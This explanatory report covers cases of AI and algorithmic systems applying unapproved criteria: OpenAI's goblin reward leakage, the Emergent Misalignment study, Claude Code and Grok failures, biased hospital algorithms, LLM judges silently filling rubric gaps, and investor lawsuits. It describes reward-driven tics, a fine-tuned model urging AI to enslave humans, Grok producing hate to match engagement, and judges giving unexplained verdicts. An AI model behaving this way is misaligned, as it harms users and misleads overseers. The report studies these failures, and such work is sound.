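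The same plaintiffs' group, Tech Justice Law, and its partners filed four more private cases on the day of the state suits, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. At the start of December 2026, the families were still arguing in San Francisco over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports.

### OpenAI's goblins

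Another misplaced reward did far less damage, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The models used the words as metaphors in answers about other subjects, for example by calling something a "little goblin". OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

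Creatures such as goblins became more common in ChatGPT's responses with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up almost 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

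The prompt explained part of this, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures, though this figure doesn't show how much higher. The signal was meant to reward a playful style, but it also rewarded the creature words that happened to come with that style.

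OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also spread to other conversations. When researchers tracked the words during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, a rise from 2 mentions to 4 would be easier to miss than a rise from 100 to 200, though both are a doubling. The same weights produce all the answers, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others.

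Later training could then strengthen the habit. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote some answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI used some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to imitate them and mentioned goblins even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

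No test score had collapsed and no training measure had spiked, so OpenAI had no obvious failure to trace to a particular change. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, and the pattern became visible only through counts over very many answers and complaints from users and staff.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress these mentions, though the tendency remained in the model's weights.

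The evidence for the cause is good but incomplete. The concentration in Nerdy responses, the bias in the reward and the parallel growth all support the same explanation. However, OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from one setting to others.

Experiments on *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, show that such side effects can be much more serious. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not mention them. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for instance recommending that AI should enslave humans.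 The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone could not have caused it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the product around the model, whose weights had not changed.

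| Change | Layer | In effect (2026) | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Reasoning setting | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | Harness | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Limit on the length of answers | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

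Anthropic made the first change on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly worse results on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the decision in a message inside the program. Users could switch back, but most did not, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The system worked as intended, but Anthropic had misjudged what users would accept. Many users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company restored the old default after about five weeks.

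The second change contained a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a *cache*, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the cache no longer holds the conversation, and the model has to process all of it again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then resume keeping the full history.

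Instead, the software went on deleting old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Because the conversation kept changing, the cache also stopped working for these sessions. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their usage allowance faster than expected.

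The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so tests that start a fresh session would miss it. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug harder to find, as did an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff could therefore run the same version as the public and not see the fault. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

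The third change was an addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did, a method known as *ablation*. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. Users may have noticed this small drop more because it came on top of other changes to the prompt.

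The first two changes made each other harder to find. Between 26 March and 7 April, someone who resumed an old session at the default setting got a model that reasoned less and lost its earlier reasoning. Another user who had switched back to high effort and always started new sessions would have seen nothing wrong. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the loss of earlier reasoning continued for three more days, so users could easily have concluded that the effort setting had never been the problem. Anthropic added the length limit six days after the bug fix, when users might have expected the trouble to be over, and it affected a model that the earlier changes had not affected.

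Anthropic said the faults together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". It began investigating user reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual complaints, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected, so a test of the model alone would have shown no change. Anthropic also ruled out the serving software as the cause early on. It credits users who sent specific examples it could reproduce. On 23 April it reset usage limits for all subscribers.

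All this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it did not make its models worse to save money. But the account includes unflattering details, and users can compare its dates and version numbers with their own records.

### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One person had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player's salary. The replies continued for several hours, and many later disappeared from X.

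xAI's explanation was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's policies, and whoever made it had got round xAI's process for reviewing code. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

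An edit to the prompt fits what people saw. Two computer scientists had already suggested it as the likely cause, because it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if one doesn't care about the effect on everything else. The explanation leaves open who made the edit and why. Many people suspected Musk because he often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, but that is not evidence that he ordered the edit. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found that Grok's prompt kept it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and the company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

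The day after the May edit, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the edit may have included an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", which Grok then applied to the Holocaust too. This is possible, but the text of that instruction came from Grok itself, and chatbots often invent such text. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

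Publishing the prompt made xAI more open, but the prompt is only one of its means of controlling Grok's behaviour. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Either something else had changed, perhaps the weights, or the tests caught ordinary variation in Grok's answers. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to be open about its other means of control as well.

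Two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code that feeds into Grok and accidentally restored instructions that the company had retired. These instructions stayed in force for 16 hours.

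xAI says that it found the harmful lines by ablation, much as Anthropic did later with its length limit. One line told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. But in a thread full of hateful posts, an instruction to match the tone asks for more hate. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement and the mood of the thread above its other values.

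This explanation accounts for more of Grok's behaviour than Musk's first comment, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, which compliance alone can't explain. But xAI based its explanation on experiments that it ran itself and described in a few sentences. Its term "deprecated code" also makes the fault sound like a technical slip, although people at xAI had written those instructions and presumably once wanted Grok to follow them.

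The safeguards xAI had announced in May were not enough. Requiring review of every prompt edit does little if an update to other code can change which instructions Grok receives. Monitoring did not stop the replies quickly either. xAI says staff noticed them on the morning of 8 July. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. the night before is 3 p.m., so Grok seems to have kept replying for at least three hours after the company knew.

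### Official responses to Grok

Governments reacted within days, and not only to the antisemitic posts. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts for insulting religious values, the founder of the Turkish republic and President Erdoğan (Global Voices, *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, 2025). Poland said the same day that it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk (Malay Mail, 2025). In Germany the lawmaker Ralf Stegner called for sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *Europe's Clash With Musk's xAI Escalates on Grok's Rants*, 2025). The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the antisemitic posts "irresponsible and dangerous".

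The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, took longer to act. This EU law requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X questions about Grok, some of them about the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announces a formal investigation, opened on 26 January 2026, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. By then a newer scandal had overshadowed the antisemitic posts, because users had been getting Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs.

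The EU fined X €120 million under the Act in late 2025, but that fine concerned the platform's blue checkmarks and other matters that predate these incidents. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discusses it almost entirely as a case about sexualised images, so the investigation may end without a finding on the prompt failures of 2025. Vergnolle also read the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Act and found that none of them assessed Grok as a risk.

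## How unapproved criteria enter a decision

A system may apply criteria that nobody approved even when the data are stable and nobody has changed the software. These criteria can come from the outcome a model learns to predict, inputs that reveal a protected trait, the code, staff who stop questioning a tool's advice, or gaps in a language model's instructions.

### A convenient target

A predictive model learns to predict an outcome, called its *target*. The outcome an organisation cares about is often hard to measure, so developers pick a proxy that the records already contain. They train the model to predict the proxy and test it against the same proxy, so the results look good. But anything that affects the proxy and not the real aim becomes a decision criterion.

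*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost summarises need efficiently and is already in many datasets.

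The team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

A check of the scores against patients' actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to lower trust and unequal treatment once they reach a doctor. People who had received less care therefore got lower scores for extra care. When the researchers simulated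 a selection that made the two groups equally ill at the cut-off, the proportion of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

To find out how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models on the same inputs. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
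|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Cost was an understandable target, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the whole industry used the same target. The manufacturer chose it deliberately but seems not to have known how it affected Black patients. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

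### Inputs that reveal a protected trait

The law forbids discrimination based on *protected traits*, such as race or sex. Developers usually leave these traits out of a model's inputs, but if outcomes in the training data differ between groups, the model can still use another input as a proxy for the trait. The bank's model might use short repayment histories in this way.

Obermeyer and colleagues note that supervisors' ratings can reflect racial and gender bias. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on such ratings of past staff, in which men average 7 and women average 6 for the same work. The model's inputs include career breaks but not sex. Women make up 80 per cent of staff who took a break and 30 per cent of those who did not. The average rating is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2 for people with a break and 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 for people without one. The model learns to deduct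 half a point for a break, from men as well as women, although breaks had no effect on anyone's work or, among people of the same sex, on their rating.

Removing career breaks may not help much, because part-time work or membership of a women's sports club carries some of the same information. Leaving out the trait itself also does not show that a model is fair. All three hospital models in the table excluded race, yet the share of selected patients who were Black ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent.

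An input can correlate with a protected trait and also predict the outcome, as income predicts loan repayment. The organisation then has to decide whether to accept the unequal effect. Massachusetts objected to such an effect in the case of Earnest, a student lender that considered the average default rate at an applicant's college.

### Rules in the code

A programmer turning an approved rule into software may add a condition that the rule does not contain, such as rejecting every form with an empty field, or may code a condition wrongly. Staff can also change a model's settings after approval, as an employee did at the hedge fund Two Sigma. In each case the program still runs, and its results look like ordinary decisions.

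Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In January 2016 the state began to use a formula instead. An assessor entered answers about the person's abilities and illnesses, and the software assigned the person to a category with a set number of hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

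*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his paid care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who represented recipients, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts.

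Some of these cuts followed from the formula itself, and others from mistakes in implementing it in software. According to The Markup (2020), the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor admitted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. Whether leaving out diabetes was a mistake is less clear, because the vendor had installed an existing version of the formula that omitted it, and the formula's designer denied that this was an error.

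The faults were discovered only because recipients sued. During questioning in court, the designer went through one plaintiff's assessment, and the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her. Anyone with the approved formula and one person's answers could have made the same check before launch. De Liban told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. Axios also reports that states are now using AI for some of the extra eligibility checks that Medicaid and food aid will require next year.

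The state court's rulings concerned how Arkansas adopted the formula, not how it was coded. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule, because the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. An adequate notice would have fixed this legal defect, but it would not have corrected the wrong hours given to people with cerebral palsy. The state responded with an emergency rule that used the same method. Griffen held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled that the emergency rule was valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). De Liban writes that the legislature later told the state to drop the system.

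### Advice that becomes the decision

Organisations often approve a tool on condition that a person makes the final decision. That condition becomes less effective if the person has little time, can't see how the tool reached its result, or has to justify disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it. The tool's output then becomes the main criterion, although the organisation approved it as one piece of evidence among several.

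In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received background information on every patient whose score was above the 55th percentile and considered whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors' review therefore corrected only a small part of the bias. Eligibility rules and differences between clinics also affected who enrolled, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

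Sometimes an organisation's own rules make a tool's output hard to override. Idaho used software to set care budgets for disabled people, and managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase the state never defined. A judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative dataset. Brown and colleagues report that the state also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs, so an unsound figure stood unless the recipient won a long and difficult appeal. Patient advocates made a similar complaint about nH Predict, an algorithm that insurers called suggestive. They told Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, that insurers treated it as a firm rule.

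### Gaps that a language model fills

Organisations also use language models as judges, to compare job applications, mark essays or grade other models' answers. The instructions may include a *rubric*, or list of criteria. Without one, the criteria stay hidden in the model's weights, as *Auto-Rubric* (2025) points out. But even a detailed rubric may not specify how to choose when its criteria conflict.

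Suppose an employer's rubric lists experience and writing, each scored from 1 to 5, and gives no weights. Candidate A scores 4 on experience and 2 on writing, and candidate B scores 2 and 4. Let w be the weight on experience and 1 − w the weight on writing.

A's total = 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w

B's total = 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

A leads by 4w − 2, where w is the weight on experience, so A wins if w is more than half, B wins if it is less, and they tie if it is exactly half. The rubric allows all three results. A model that regularly picks A, whichever candidate comes first in the prompt, is in effect giving experience more than half the weight, and nobody at the employer approved that weighting. Seeing the model make more choices can narrow the range of possible weights. If it still prefers A when A's writing score drops to 1, A's lead is 5w − 3, so the implied weight on experience is above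 60 per cent.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this *silent value completion*, which means naming a winner without stating the extra premise needed to reach that verdict. The term describes only the verdict, not the model's internal reasoning or intent. If a model picked A and explained that it had put experience first, it would have completed the rubric openly, and the employer could accept or reject the premise.

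A rubric without weights can still settle some comparisons. Under the *strict Pareto rule*, A beats B only if A is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which means A would win under any positive weights. If they match on every criterion, they tie. If each is better on something, there is no verdict, because a large enough weight on one criterion could make either of them win.

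### What TradeoffBench found

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether models follow this rule. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to 700 simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, with five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The rule gives a winner in 2,566 pairs, and the answers are equal in 289. The criteria conflict in the other 1,345. For example, both answers in one pair correctly state that 66 is larger than 11, but only the first includes all the required facts and only the second keeps to the word limit.

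The team first tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The prompt listed which answer had won each criterion, so the models did not have to judge the answers themselves. The prompt also stated the Pareto rule and banned weights, priorities and majority voting. All six models were right on every pair with a clear winner and every equal pair, but they also named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the conflicts.

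The team then swapped the two answers and ran the test again. The worst model, GLM-4-9B, had named a winner in 1,091 conflicts, but in 766 of them it chose whichever answer came first both times. Its high error rate therefore reflects the order of the answers more than any weighting of the criteria. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and every one favoured the answer that had won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote.

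Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Ordinary rubrics contain no such rule, so Pan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol with and without it, using the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, the model named no winner in any of the 400 comparisons. Without the rule, it named one in 176 (44 per cent), although its own criterion-by-criterion report showed a conflict every time and the prompt allowed it to withhold a verdict. In 119 of the 400 comparisons (29.8 per cent), it did not state what had decided the winner. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

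How often GPT-6.1-sol named a winner depended heavily on how the criteria split.

| Criteria won by each answer | Comparisons | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

If one answer had won more criteria, the model either chose that answer or named no winner. Candidates A and B won one criterion each, so a model with this habit would usually decline to choose between them. But if the employer split "experience" into "years worked" and "seniority", A might win two criteria to one, and the model would usually pick A. Splitting a criterion would therefore give it more weight, even if the rubric's author only wanted to be thorough.

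On real answers to users' requests, GPT-6.1-sol explained its choices more often. It named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported, and stated the trade-off in 29. With the Pareto rule added, it stopped naming winners in conflicts it reported, but it did not always identify a conflict where people did. On 23 pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, it still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses, because it had scored the criteria differently from the raters, and a rule for weighing helpfulness against truthfulness does not determine those scores.

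TradeoffBench shows that a model can report a conflict accurately and then resolve it without explanation. It does not measure how often silent completion happens in practice, because the researchers built the tasks and chose how many conflicts to include.

An employer can close the gap without fixing an exact weight. If it declares that experience counts for 55 to 70 per cent, A beats B by 0.2 to 0.8 points throughout that range. But a declared range may not match what people want. Pan and colleagues applied a similar range, 20 to 40 per cent for each of four criteria, to human ratings of AI answers. The range settled more comparisons than the Pareto rule, but 3.9 per cent of the additional verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice, compared with 0.9 per cent of the Pareto verdicts.

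Some grading software scores each criterion separately and then adds up the scores, usually with equal weights, as *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Equal weighting is also a choice that someone should approve. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes that a language model set the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs, and the resulting weights predicted preferences better than equal weights did. A committee could at least read those weights before approving them, though the paper warns that a model may lack the knowledge to set them in fields such as healthcare.

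### Human assessors fill gaps too

One objection is that every rubric leaves room for judgement, often on purpose, and that human assessors also fill the gaps without explanation. The human ratings support this. On seven of the 23 conflicting pairs, raters who agreed about which answer was better on each criterion gave opposite overall verdicts. On four of those seven, even raters with identical scores on every criterion disagreed overall. An employer that knowingly leaves the weighting to its managers has in a sense approved whatever weighting they choose, and it could leave the choice to a model in the same way.

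The usual reply is that different people fill the gap differently, while one model repeats the same choice in every case. Suppose ten managers at different firms independently compare A with B, and each is equally likely to prefer either. The chance that B loses all ten comparisons is 1 in 1,024. If all ten firms use one model that favours experience, and B has less of it than A, B loses every time, and so do other candidates with B's strengths. Creel and Hellman call a system that makes uniform judgements across much of a sector an "algorithmic leviathan", a term cited in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025).

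There is limited evidence that shared hiring models already shut people out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined models from the vendor pymetrics, which score applicants on how they play a set of games. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score from both, but very few people in the data had applied to two. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systematic exclusion at all. The case for concern is stronger when a single large employer screens 10,000 applicants with one model, because it is applying one policy to all of them and could have reviewed that policy in advance.

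The reply also depends on the model being consistent, which TradeoffBench supports only in part. GPT-6.1-sol picked the same winner in both orders for 73 of the 200 conflicting pairs, and the six smaller models did so in at most 13 per cent of conflicts. When order affects the result, a candidate can win by coming first in the prompt, and no employer would approve that criterion either. An update can also change how a model fills gaps, as Yang and colleagues found with unstated requirements. Forty managers are unlikely to change their priorities on the same day, but a new model version could change the weighting for every applicant at once. A consistent bias in one model is at least easier to correct than forty managers' different habits, because the employer can write a weight into the rubric and run the same candidates again.

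## Investor lawsuits over models that misjudged changing markets

When a company's model misjudges a market, the share price may fall and shareholders may sue. American securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, so shareholders can't win just by showing that the model was wrong. The dispute is over what executives said about the model and, for most claims, what they knew when they said it.

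Investors mainly rely on two provisions. Under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, they must show that a company misled them about something important, that it did so with intent to deceive or extreme recklessness (*scienter*), and that they lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the documents a company uses to register shares for sale, but the company can be liable for even an innocent mistake in them. It can still avoid liability by proving that something else caused the loss.

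The law also treats forecasts leniently. A company usually isn't liable for a forecast if it identifies the statement as a forecast and warns of the specific risks, or if investors can't show that it knew the forecast was false. Saying "our model prices homes accurately" is therefore riskier than saying "we expect our model to cope with a recession".

In *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), the consultancy CRA counted 87 investor class actions over statements about AI between 2021 and March 2026. Of these, 25 involved alleged limitations or failures of the AI, and 22 included a Section 11 claim.

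### Opendoor

Opendoor buys homes directly from owners and resells them. Its algorithm generates an initial offer, staff adjust it for the home's condition, and the company deducts a 5 per cent service charge. The algorithm has to estimate what a home is worth now and what it will sell for later.

When Opendoor joined the stock market in December 2020, it told investors that its algorithms could "dynamically adjust to leading market indicators" and react to economic conditions in real time. It said this let it keep its yearly *contribution margin* (roughly, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of buying and selling homes) between 4 and 6 per cent, whatever the state of the housing market. The margin was 12.6 per cent at the end of 2020 and 4 per cent a year later. After the housing market turned, Opendoor lost money on 42 per cent of its sales in August 2022, and its margin for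 that quarter was minus 0.7 per cent. By November its shares had fallen 94 per cent since the listing.

These losses could have occurred even if the algorithm had adjusted. Suppose Opendoor correctly values a house at $400,000, pays $380,000 after its service charge, and spends $8,000 on repairs and selling costs. If prices hold steady, it makes $12,000. If they fall by 4 per cent before the sale, it receives $384,000 and loses $4,000. An algorithm that lowered its offers as soon as prices began to fall would protect later purchases, but not the houses Opendoor already owned. The company had warned investors about this risk.

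The plaintiffs, mainly public pension funds, alleged that the algorithm could not price homes accurately even in a rising market, and that people did much of the pricing work. One former employee estimated that human analysts reviewed about half of the properties. Another said that managers told analysts not to use the algorithm for final offers because it was never accurate.

Judge Michael Liburdi of the US District Court for the District of Arizona ruled on these claims in *In re Opendoor Technologies Incorporated Securities Litigation* (2024). At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He rejected the claim about hidden human pricing because Opendoor had told investors that its pricing team reviewed and finalised each offer. But he found that six statements, including the one about dynamic adjustment, could have misled investors into thinking that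 the algorithm was pricing homes accurately at the time. He also rejected the defence that such statements were just vague optimism, because whether an algorithm adjusts to the market is a factual matter.

Liburdi nevertheless dismissed the case. The plaintiffs mentioned Opendoor's internal tests but did not allege that any test had shown the algorithm to be inaccurate or that executives had seen such a result. They also failed to identify an announcement that revealed the earlier inaccuracy to the market. News of the losses in 2022 suggested that the algorithm might be struggling with a sudden slowdown, not that it had been inaccurate all along.

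Concept drift can help a company in court. If the link between a home's features and its resale price changed in 2022, a 2020 statement that the algorithm was accurate may have been true when it was made. Repeating the statement becomes legally risky once executives have seen the errors grow. A promise that the algorithm adjusts to changing markets is about how it behaves under drift, so a downturn directly tests whether the promise was true.

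In May 2024 Liburdi revived the Section 11 claims over that promise. Law360's *Federal Judge Narrowly Vacates Securities Claims Dismissal After Reconsideration* (2024) reports that he this time found an adequate connection between the statement and the investors' losses. The plaintiffs chose not to refile the fraud claims, according to *In re Opendoor Technologies Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case history by their lead lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow.

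Opendoor agreed to pay $39 million, and Liburdi gave final approval on 7 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod*, 2026). The company denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long case (Real Estate News, 2025). It did not have to change its practices (Williams, *Opendoor Pays $39 Million to Settle Claims It Misrepresented Predictive Powers*, 2025). No court decided whether the algorithm could do what Opendoor had said it could.

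### Zillow

Zillow, which runs property websites, entered the same business in 2018 with Zillow Offers. It wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024. The shareholders who later sued allege that in early 2021 it was missing its targets, partly because its model underestimated how fast prices were rising. In June Zillow announced an upgrade that would let the model react faster to the market.

The shareholders allege that Zillow also began a scheme called Project Ketchup that summer. Staff added "overlays" that raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 per cent above the prices set by both the algorithm and the human analysts. Zillow allegedly tried to recover the money by spending less on renovations, until contractors began refusing jobs and unsold homes piled up. Meanwhile, its executives told investors that its algorithms had improved and that demand from sellers was strong.

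On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers because home prices had proved too hard to forecast. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and cut a quarter of its staff. Its shares fell 32 per cent in two days.

Zillow's explanation suggests drift, whereas the shareholders allege a deliberate policy of overpaying. Both could be right, since a company can overpay on purpose and also misjudge where prices are going. But the overlays would have raised costs even if every forecast had been perfect. If the allegations are true, management chose the overlays, so the system did what Zillow intended and investors received a false description of it. In the Two Sigma case, by contrast, an employee changed models without approval.

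In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), Judge Thomas Zilly of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let the case proceed except for claims based on two statements about the future, one of which described some cost improvements as "durable". Liburdi later used this ruling to distinguish Opendoor, which had disclosed its human adjustments, from Zillow, which allegedly had not.

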